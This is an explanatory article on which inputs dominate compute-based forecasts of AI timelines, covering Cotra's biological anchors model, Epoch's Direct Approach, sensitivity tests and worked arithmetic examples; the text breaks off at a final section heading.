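# Which inputs dominate compute-based forecasts of AI timelines: the sensitivity studies

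## How a compute-based model produces a date, and how its sensitivity is measured

A compute-based model of AI timelines forecasts when developers will be able to build a very capable AI system. The modeler estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, then works out the year in which a developer could afford that much. In training, a developer runs a system over large amounts of data and adjusts it until it performs well. Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations (FLOP).

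Ajeya Cotra published the best-known model of this kind in 2020, while at the funder Open Philanthropy. Its median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution, was about 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back from 2026, most of the model held up well, but its date was about twenty years too late. The error came mainly from one input, the speed at which algorithms improve. Cotra had estimated it at roughly 30% a year, but it was later measured at about 200%.

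Sensitivity analysis is the standard way to find which inputs could move a forecast by decades. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which establishes how uncertain a model's output is. Sensitivity analysis allocates that uncertainty to the inputs.

### Requirement, current level and growth

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, divides Cotra's model into two questions: how much computation transformative AI would take with the algorithms of 2020, and when a developer could afford it. The answer to the second depends on how fast algorithms improve, hardware gets cheaper and willingness to spend grows. Epoch AI later built an interactive forecast with the same parts, using its own estimate of the computation required. The models that followed also have these parts, with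 some additions.

Because algorithms keep improving, modelers use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, effective compute triples on the same hardware. The compute requirement is the effective compute a system needs to reach the modeler's milestone.

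Modelers forecast different milestones. Cotra and Epoch forecast transformative AI, while the AI Futures Project forecasts an Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Dates from different models are therefore not directly comparable, and the choice of milestone alone can make a large difference to the date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

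### The arrival formula

With a requirement, a current level and a growth rate in hand, the date becomes what Astral Codex Ten calls "a matter of simple division":

years to arrival = (log₁₀ of the requirement − log₁₀ of the current level) ÷ g

The base-ten logarithm counts factors of ten, or orders of magnitude, so the logarithm of 10^27 is 27. The difference in the brackets is how many orders of magnitude effective compute still has to grow, and g is its growth in orders of magnitude per year. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the growth rates of spending, hardware and algorithms, whose effects multiply, add up to g.

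If compute grows by g orders of magnitude per year, raising the requirement by one order of magnitude delays arrival by 1/g years, whether the original gap was two orders of magnitude or twelve. Raising the estimate of the current level by one order of magnitude moves arrival earlier by the same amount.

The derivative of the arrival time with respect to the growth rate g is −gap/g², which equals minus the arrival time divided by g. Growth that is 10% faster therefore cuts the remaining time by about 9%, and the number of years cut is proportional to the gap. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), but it actually grew 10.7-fold (1.03 orders of magnitude). Over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the formula gives about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

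The growth rate g matters less relative to the other inputs as the milestone gets closer. At g = 1.2, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by about ten months, whatever the gap. Raising g from 1.2 to 1.3 brings the date forward by almost five months when the gap is six orders of magnitude, but by only about seven weeks when it is two. A modeler who thinks the milestone is near should therefore worry mostly about the requirement and the current level.

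### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that developers can put 10^27 operations into a training run today, that the milestone requires 10^33, and that effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, with 0.5 coming from spending, 0.2 from cheaper hardware and 0.5 from algorithms. The gap is six orders of magnitude, so the milestone arrives in 6 / 1.2 = 5 years.

These values are fairly close to measured ones. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year (0.54 orders of magnitude) and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold (0.17). The sum of the two matches Epoch's separate estimate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for the growth of training compute. For algorithms, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and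 trends?* (2025) cites an Epoch estimate of threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude.

Now suppose that spending stops growing after year 3. Something like this could happen. According to Epoch AI, the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's AI computation, which has let them grow faster than the total supply, and this may stop being possible within a few years. After three years, developers have covered 3.6 orders of magnitude. The remaining 2.4, at 0.7 a year, take another 3.4 years, so the milestone arrives after 6.4 years. The table adds a harder milestone.

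| Requirement | Spending keeps growing | Spending growth stops after year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 5.0 years | 6.4 years |
| 10^36 | 7.5 years | 10.7 years |

The three extra orders of magnitude add 2.5 years while spending is growing and 4.3 years once it has stopped, because each order of magnitude takes 1/1.2 years in the first case and 1/0.7 years in the second.

The split of g among its sources does not affect the 5-year figure, but it considerably affects the 6.4-year figure. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that outside estimates of the computation behind Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. If the split in the example were 0.2 from spending, 0.2 from hardware and 0.8 from algorithms, the total would still be 1.2, but the end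 of spending growth would delay arrival only to 5.4 years.

### Growth that changes along the way

The formula holds g constant for simplicity. When growth varies, the milestone arrives in the year when accumulated growth equals the gap, as in the simple example with the spending stop. Recent data give some reason to let g vary. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed figures that OpenAI published on how badly its pretrained models, before any further training, predict unseen text. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster. Prediction error is not effective compute, so that factor of seven can't go directly into the formula. But a modeler who fitted g to the earlier years would be projecting a trend that seems to have broken.

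Three concepts describe how growth can come to depend on AI itself.

AI-assisted research creates a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, which produces better algorithms, which produce better AI. In a model with this loop, the part of g that comes from algorithms rises as the gap closes.

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, progress speeds up when r is above one and slows down when r is below one.

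The substitution parameter, ρ, describes how easily one input or task can replace another. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and the further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcest one limits output.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes a formula for the middle of that scale, ρ = 0, in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computation to the power 0.45. Doubling labor alone then multiplies progress by 1.46. If ρ were below zero, the gain from each doubling of labor would shrink as labor grew and computation stayed fixed.

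If AI assistance doubles the rate of algorithmic progress from year 2 onward in the worked example, developers cover 2.4 orders of magnitude in the first two years and the remaining 3.6 at a rate of 1.7 per year. The milestone then arrives after 4.1 years instead of 5.

Treating effective compute as a plain product can mislead because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which one design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If such algorithms are common, slower growth in computation also slows the algorithm term, so the three growth rates are no longer independent and can't simply be added. Davidson guesses that the distortion is small, given how companies probably measure their own progress,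 and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

### Kinds of sensitivity test

The simplest test changes one input and holds the rest fixed. It measures the input's swing, which is the change in the forecast date when the input moves from the low to the high end of its plausible range. Tarantola and colleagues report that local methods of this sort still dominate in practically every discipline, and they criticize them for missing interactions between inputs. The table above shows one such interaction. Raising the requirement to 10^36 delays the date by 2.5 years and stopping the growth of spending delays it by 1.4, which add up to 3.9 years, but making both changes together delays it by 5.7.

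Monte Carlo sampling varies all the inputs at once. The modeler gives each input a probability distribution, draws a value from each, computes the result, and repeats this thousands of times. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) drew six inputs 200,000 times to test whether AI could set off a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with hardware and human labor fixed. An explosion occurred in 49% of draws. Tadepalli notes that this is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Sampling like this is uncertainty analysis, and we can't tell from the 49% alone which of the six inputs matters.

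A modeler can measure sensitivity by splitting the output's variance among the inputs, usually with a method the mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced in 1993. An input's first-order Sobol index is the share of that variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the input exactly while the others stayed uncertain. In Tadepalli's model, the yearly gain in efficiency has the highest index, at 45%. Efficiency here means the research AI does per unit of computation on tasks it can already do. The growth of research staff is next at 11%, and no other input exceeds 2%. Learning all five inputs other than the efficiency gain would remove 24% of the variance. The remaining 31% comes from interactions, and removing it requires learning the efficiency gain and at least one other input.

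Another test puts one person's inputs into another person's model. John Crox did this with the takeoff model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, replacing Davidson's assumptions with Epoch's measured growth rates. Astral Codex Ten reports that this moved the model's date from 2043 to 2030. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a similar test, in which participants in a forecasting tournament supplied values for Cotra's model. The participants' own dates for transformative AI were later than the dates the model produced from their numbers. Since the inputs were their own, they either doubted the model's structure or had in mind obstacles that it leaves out.

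The last kind of test removes or replaces a mechanism. Removing the feedback from the worked example moves arrival from 4.1 years back to 5. Replacing a mechanism can have a much larger effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of the computation that developers use for experiments, which rules out a software-only acceleration and ties progress to the growth of computation. In the example with the spending stop, growth in physical computation falls from 0.7 to 0.2 after year 3. Under this rule, the algorithm rate falls in proportion, from 0.5 to 0.14, and the milestone arrives after 10 years instead of the original 6.4. Both versions use the same numerical inputs, so sampling from the input ranges would not have revealed the difference.

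### Why rankings differ between studies

How a sensitivity study ranks its inputs by importance depends on the range the modeler gave each one, and estimates of algorithmic progress leave the modeler a wide choice. The paper on *GATE* (2025), Epoch's model of AI and the economy, cites an early estimate that effective compute doubles every 16 months, or grows by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a newer estimate of about sixfold a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a yearly fall of 1.76 orders of magnitude in the computation that later developers need to match a level of ability others have already reached. Epoch AI warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change some of them by close to a factor of ten.

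The next table applies narrow and wide ranges to the illustrative example, with spending growing throughout.

| Input | Range | Years to arrival | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 10^32 to 10^34 | 4.2 to 5.8 | 1.7 years |
| Requirement | 10^30 to 10^36 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 5.0 years |
| Algorithm rate | 0.4 to 0.6 | 5.5 to 4.6 | 0.8 years |
| Algorithm rate | 0.23 to 1.76 | 6.5 to 2.4 | 4.0 years |

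Using the same formula, a modeler who is fairly sure of the requirement and accepts the published spread of algorithm estimates will rank algorithms first, while one who is unsure of the requirement and trusts a single algorithm estimate will rank the requirement first.

The same thing happens in published work. Tadepalli's efficiency condition for an explosion is that the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff exceeds one. A given percentage change in either rate moves this ratio by nearly the same amount. Efficiency growth nevertheless has a share of 45% and staff growth only 11%, because the range for efficiency growth runs from 0.42 to 2.02, almost a factor of five, while the range for staff growth runs from 0.64 to 1.15, less than a factor of two. The ranking therefore reflects how uncertain the current estimates are, and better measurement of efficiency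 would change it.

An input with no range accounts for none of the variance in the forecast. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, who objected that Cotra's model uses single fixed values for the halving time of computing prices and the efficiency of algorithms. A variance split of that model would have assigned no variance to the input that turned out to be furthest off, unless someone had first given it a distribution.

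The ranking also depends on which output the modeler examines. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In Tadepalli's variance split, the time horizon's growth rate accounts for a share that rounds to zero, partly because the condition it feeds into already holds in 85% of draws. But if a modeler used the same growth rate to project when AI will manage tasks of some required length, it would replace g in the arrival formula, and the low end of Tadepalli's range would put the date 50% further away than the high end. Similarly, a spending stop in year 3 has no effect on the chance of arrival before year 3.

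Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interpreted a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. Davidson concluded that AI was already better at research than expected and improving faster, so the gap was smaller and the growth rate higher, and moved strongly toward an earlier date for the full automation of AI research. Davidson's view on whether progress would then accelerate with hardware held fixed changed only moderately. Extra labor had already produced a roughly twofold speed-up without a shortage of computation limiting it, but a shortage could still occur later.

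## Biological anchors and the size of the compute requirement

The compute required for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms was the most uncertain part of the model in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). In an interview with Filan (2021), published as *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined AI as transformative if it makes economic growth about ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

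The model's forecast date assumes that developers train a single transformative system. They might reach transformative AI sooner by combining several specialized systems, or later if they lack the data.

In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil and others were already using the brain as a yardstick. They expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, which put the date somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early because it left out the compute needed to find the right program, which in machine learning is the compute used for training.

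### The neural network anchors

An anchor is a biological quantity that serves as a starting point for the requirement. Cotra used six, and gave most of the weight to three that assume a model about as large as the brain, trained the way developers train neural networks today. For these, the requirement is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values. K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

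Cotra's value for F starts from the brain's synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one to ten arithmetic operations, so the brain performs around 10^15 operations per second. Critics usually object that neurons may do much more computation internally. Cotra answers that synapses outnumber neurons a thousand to one, so the work inside a neuron would dominate the total only if it took more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse firing.

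Cotra then set F at 10^16, ten times the brain estimate. Human designs tend to be roughly 100 times less efficient than evolved ones, but a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which lowers the requirement by about a factor of ten. The ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks gives a P of about 3 × 10^14.

Cotra called the effective horizon length, H, the biggest source of uncertainty, and considered everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately. But a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years. Each training example might need to cover a comparable span. On the other hand, human feedback can stand in for distant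 consequences, long reasoning can be broken into short steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

Cotra split the range into three anchors, with median horizons of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. For the middle horizon, the formula gives 10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^35 operations. Cotra's median for this anchor, calculated from full distributions over the inputs, is lower, at 3 × 10^34.

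### Lifetime, genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 operations per second by the billion seconds (32 years) it takes a person to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 operations. Cotra raised this to 10^27, partly because AI systems already needed far more data than a person sees. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text.

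Even 10^27 FLOP seemed too low a training requirement to Cotra, because companies could nearly have afforded a run that size and would have had strong reason to try one. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP.

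The genome anchor keeps F at 10^16 and a horizon of years but cuts the parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The theory is that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains. The anchor's median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra was skeptical because, if the theory were right, training a small model to learn a new video game as fast as a person does would have cost only about $2 million in 2020, and nobody had done it.

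The evolution anchor counts all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each performing 10,000 operations per second, like a nematode worm, over 10^16 seconds. This gives 10^41 operations.

### From six requirements to one date

For each year, the model estimates the largest training run a developer could afford and lowers each anchor's compute requirement to reflect better algorithms. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by that year is the weighted share of the requirement distributions that falls within that run's compute. Cotra gave a 10% probability to even the evolution anchor being too low, and assumed that transformative AI would then not arrive this century.

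According to Epoch AI, Cotra's forecast gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Cotra assumed that, from 2025 onward, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, and spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The starting point was a $1 billion run of 4 × 10^26 operations in 2025, close to the 5 × 10^26 of Grok 4.

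Under these assumptions, effective compute grows by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year until spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042, and by about 0.25 a year after that. The last column of the table uses these rates in the arrival formula to date each anchor's median, counting algorithmic gains from 2025. These dates are rough arithmetic rather than Cotra's published results, and the late ones are probably too early, because Cotra also limited how far algorithms and hardware could improve.

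| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Weight | Rough date if it were the only anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 2036 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 2043 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2047 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2061 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2073 |
| None of these | higher | 10% | after 2100 |

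The weights are symmetric around the medium-horizon anchor, with 35% on smaller compute requirements and 35% on larger ones. This explains why, as Astral Codex Ten observed, removing all the other anchors barely changes the model's forecast date.

### Which inputs move the date

Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of the affordability forecast alongside the best guess, and a template where readers could enter their own values. The next table varies the inputs more simply, using the arrival formula to change one at a time from the medium-horizon date of 2047.

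| Input | Range | Date | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of anchor | lifetime to evolution | 2029 to 2073 | 44 years |
| Training horizon | short to long | 2036 to 2061 | 25 years |
| Brain computation | 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second | 2041 to 2054 | 13 years |
| Algorithmic progress | requirement halves every 13 to 36 months | 2039 to 2048 | 9 years |
| Hardware price | halves every 2 to 3.5 years | 2044 to 2050 | 6 years |
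| Spending ceiling | 1% to 0.1% of GDP | 2047 to 2051 | 4 years |

The range for algorithms is the one Cotra found in earlier studies, and the range for hardware covers the trends she considered. The tenfold change in the spending ceiling is only an illustration.

The compute requirement comes first because its uncertainty is so large compared with the growth rate. The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude takes 2.6 years to cover at a growth rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, or 4 years at 0.25. The growth inputs vary by at most a factor of three, and each supplies only part of the total growth.

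How fast spending grows has even less effect than its ceiling. Doubling spending every 18 months instead of every two years would not change the medium-horizon date, because spending reaches the ceiling before 2047 either way. Much slower growth does matter. Hadshar found that the model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 fell to 60% with the tournament participants' forecasts of lower spending and slower hardware progress.

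The table is most misleading in its low ranking of algorithmic progress, because the true value turned out to be outside the table's range. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the medium-horizon date moves from 2047 to about 2036, a bigger change than the whole range in the table produces.

Cotra's main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match the 2012 system AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow benchmarks they can optimize directly than they would on a transformative task. Astral Codex Ten explains that this went wrong because matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to gain, and progress at the frontier was faster. Cotra had warned that this part of the model was the least researched.

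### Where the spread in the requirement comes from

Cotra told Filan that the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The medians and weights in the first table show where most of that range comes from. Leaving out the 10% for "none of these", the weighted standard deviation of the anchors' medians is about 3.5 orders of magnitude. The lifetime and evolution anchors account for almost 60% of the variance between the medians, although they have only a sixth of the weight. Most of the rest comes from the difference between the short and long horizons.

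Uncertainty about brain computation (F) contributes less than the choice of anchor. Cotra put it at a couple of orders of magnitude. If that means a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a one-standard-deviation increase in F raises a neural network anchor by about 1.8 orders of magnitude, because a larger F also means a larger P, which enters the formula with an exponent of 0.8. The resulting variance is about 3, roughly a quarter of the variance between the anchors.

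The horizon and the weights are also the inputs with the least evidence. Cotra considered a simple scheme in which a fraction q of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. No one had measured q, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which moves the date by about 21 years.

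Cotra thought it about 80% likely that the amount of compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but could see how someone else might say one third. A probability of one third would put the median requirement close to the evolution anchor and the date around 2070.

Doubling the estimate of brain computation raises the medium-horizon requirement by about half an order of magnitude and delays the forecast date by about two years. A tenfold increase delays it by seven years, and a twenty-year delay would take an increase of about 600-fold. These figures contradict the 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues, which claims without a source that "modest changes in biological efficiency estimates" can shift the model's predictions by decades.

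The claim is true of the horizon and the choice of anchor, if those count as biological estimates, but the plausible changes in them are very large. It is also less true now than in 2020. At the growth rate Epoch has measured, 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, a tenfold change in brain computation moves the date by less than two years, and a twenty-year shift would take a change of about 20 orders of magnitude.

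### Objections to anchoring on the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known criticism in a 2021 essay that called biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the anchors and expected a paradigm shift that no estimate of algorithmic progress could capture. For example, nobody could have built a working airplane in 1900 with any amount of materials, but by 1920 it was routine. On this view, we can learn little about how much computation an AI needs from how much a brain performs, because an AI could use computation in a completely different way.

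Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how transformative AI would be developed. He also argued, in the 2021 Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the date when developers can afford to train one enormous model is a soft upper limit, because they would reach transformative AI sooner if they found a better method than this brute-force one.

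I think the bounding argument is the stronger of the two replies, but an upper limit can't support a median, and readers mostly took away the median. The argument also holds only if brute force would work at the scale of the chosen anchor, which Cotra doubted in at least 10% of cases.

Yudkowsky also argued that the date would be earlier than Cotra's because either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find a new paradigm while they waited. Astral Codex Ten judges that deep learning did succeed quickly. So far there has been no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected, and growth in computation and algorithmic efficiency has tracked progress well. Cotra's framework has therefore held up better than Yudkowsky predicted, though the date it produced has held up less well.

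*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes a different complaint, that a compute requirement spread over more than 20 orders of magnitude should not reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. Cotra largely agreed, and told Filan that people should still be very uncertain after reading the report. But Cotra thought the report corrected a habit of expecting AI either any day now or in some 70 years, because the anchors also give weight to the years in between.

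The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model's forecast depended almost entirely on the assumption that hardware keeps getting cheaper. If the price of computation stayed at its 2025 level, the medium-horizon date would move from 2047 to about 2066, which partly supports the objection. But halting algorithmic progress would have the same effect, since Cotra gave the two similar growth rates.

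*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* is a post about whether the cost of that anchor might fall more slowly than that of the others. One reply argued that developers will never get anywhere near the anchor, so how fast its cost falls matters only if timelines are very long. That seems right for the median, but the anchor's weight accounts for much of the probability that Cotra gave to dates late in the century.

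### The 2020 numbers today

By 2022 Cotra had brought the median forward to 2040, and the original estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Comparing them with current training runs requires adjusting them for algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six years of progress lower every requirement by a factor of about 700. At the newer estimate of sixfold a year, the factor is about 47,000.

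| Anchor | 2020 algorithms | After threefold gains | After sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 4 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^29 |

Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations exceed the lifetime requirement in both cases, and the economy is not growing ten times faster, so the lifetime anchor was too low. The short-horizon anchor has also failed if the sixfold estimate is right. Astral Codex Ten rejects it because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and by early 2026 they were close to managing tasks that take a day. It also considers the long-horizon anchor unlikely, because people can split most projects into pieces that take less than a year.

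The remaining anchor, medium-horizon, was also Cotra's favorite. It is about five orders of magnitude beyond Grok 4 if gains are threefold and about three if they are sixfold. This difference of 1.8 orders of magnitude is as large as the effect of a tenfold error in the estimate of brain computation.

Later modelers have mostly stopped using the brain to estimate the compute requirement. Epoch's Direct Approach derives it from how prediction error falls as training runs grow, and the AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on measured time horizons.

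## Epoch's Direct Approach and the two guesses behind its requirement

Epoch's Direct Approach comes from Barnett and Besiroglu's *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). They asked how much training compute a language model would need before an expert could no longer tell a long passage of its text from a person's. They treated that amount as an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI, reasoning that a model can do a scientist's work if its papers pass for a scientist's. Epoch AI's interactive forecast, which uses this bound, gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median arrival year of 2029.

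The requirement depends on the measured fall in prediction error and on two guesses: how long the passage should be, and how much worse people are than an ideal judge at spotting a machine.

### How a judge tells a model from a person

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers score it by its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Real text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. The reducible loss, ε, is the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that minimum.

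The reducible loss, ε, is also the average evidence each token gives a judge who is deciding whether a model wrote a passage. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and reads one token at a time. An ideal judge knows both the model's probabilities and the true ones, and can update the odds correctly after every token. On average, each token moves the natural logarithm of the odds by ε toward the right answer. Being 90% sure means odds of 9 to 1, or a logarithm of 2.2. A judge who stops there is right nine times in ten and wrong once, so the average evidence at stopping is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2 = 1.76, and the ideal judge needs about 1.76/ε tokens.

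People miss much of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that human judges update in the right direction but more slowly, by a constant slowdown factor s. The number of tokens a human judge needs, which they call the model's K-performance, is then

K = 1.76 × s / ε

With a reducible loss of 0.01, an ideal judge needs 176 tokens, and a judge with a slowdown factor of 50 needs 8,800.

### From loss to compute

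To find the compute that brings the loss down to a given level, Barnett and Besiroglu used the Chinchilla scaling law, which a DeepMind team fitted in 2022 to more than 400 language models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. The exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A training run takes about 6 × N × D operations.

For any compute budget, the best split between parameters and data keeps the last two terms in a fixed proportion, so cutting the reducible loss tenfold means cutting each term tenfold. That takes 10^(1/0.34) ≈ 10^2.9 times as many parameters and 10^(1/0.28) ≈ 10^3.6 times as many tokens. Multiplying the two gives 10^6.5 times as much compute. Equivalently, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), about −0.15.

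Since ε = 1.76 × s / K, the requirement is proportional to (K/s)^6.5. A tenfold longer passage (K) raises it by 6.5 orders of magnitude and a tenfold larger slowdown factor (s) lowers it by the same amount, so the errors cancel if both guesses are ten times too high.

The equations in the 2023 paper give the same exponent. Its text calls the relationship between compute and K-performance linear, but only their logarithms are linearly related. The paper also omits the exponent 1/(α + β), which the minimization gives, from a constant in the optimal split. This changes the size of the requirement but not its sensitivity to the guesses.

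At the middle of Epoch's ranges, K is about 21,000 tokens and s is 53, so the reducible loss has to fall to 0.0044. By the formula, this takes 4 × 10^15 parameters, 5 × 10^18 training tokens and about 10^35 operations, close to the 3 × 10^34 of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The DeepMind team trained models with up to about 16 billion parameters on up to about 500 billion tokens, which is at most 5 × 10^22 operations, so the forecast extends their law by twelve orders of magnitude in operations.

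Because the result is an upper bound, Epoch AI multiplies the gap between it and 10^25, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. This lowers the median requirement from 10^35 to about 10^32, and a tenfold change in either guess then moves it by about 4.65 orders of magnitude instead of 6.5. Three years of algorithmic progress since 2023 lower the requirement further, to about 6 × 10^30 if efficiency improves threefold a year and 7 × 10^29 if it improves sixfold. These figures are three to four orders of magnitude above Grok 4's training compute.

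### The poll

Both guesses came from an internal poll of Epoch's staff. For K-performance, the poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Epoch AI anchored K-performance to the length of a typical scientific paper, which it puts at about 5,600 tokens, but the median is nearly four times that. Setting the median to the length of one paper would lower the requirement by 2.7 orders of magnitude.

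The poll's median for the slowdown factor was 53, with a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch calls this perhaps the most subjective of its parameters, since nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges recognize a model's text. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment that could supply the data.

In the blog post *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett suggests a rough check. If Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built using its scaling law, could reason coherently over the length of a tweet but not of a short blog post, the slowdown factor would be between 10 and 50. This led Barnett to a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 operations. One reader applied the same check to ChatGPT and chose a range of 25 to 75, which moved the median date only from about 2041 to 2042. The middle of that range is close to the middle of the poll's, so the reader had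 mainly narrowed the guess.

Each guess has a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 0.8 orders of magnitude. The requirement depends on their ratio raised to the power 6.5, which gives it a standard deviation of seven orders of magnitude. The middle 80% of its distribution spans 18 orders of magnitude, or 13 after the 5/7 adjustment. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticized Cotra's requirement for spanning more than 20.

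Epoch also treated the law's exponents as uncertain, giving each a standard deviation of 0.05. Lowering β from 0.28 to 0.23 raises the unadjusted median requirement from 10^35 to 10^39. Even so, the two guesses account for roughly three quarters of the variance in the requirement.

### What the guesses do to the date

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) reports the effect of changing the guesses in the interactive model, whose median was then 2033. The second column of the table applies the formula above to the middle of each range tested, and the dates are Convergence Analysis' results.

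| Range entered (10th to 90th percentile) | Change in requirement (orders of magnitude) | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's defaults | 0 | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor 5 to 100 instead of 6.6 to 433 | +1.8 | 2039 |
| K-performance ten times longer at both ends | +4.7 | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor 2 to 5 | +5.7 | 2076 |

The first change delays the date by 3.4 years per order of magnitude and the last by 7.5, because the model limits spending, algorithmic gains and some hardware gains. The last range is also so narrow that it rules out judges being easy to fool.

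Changes in the other direction had little effect. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025, because the model takes into account that runs of 10^25 operations had not produced transformative AI.

### Epoch's correction to the scaling law

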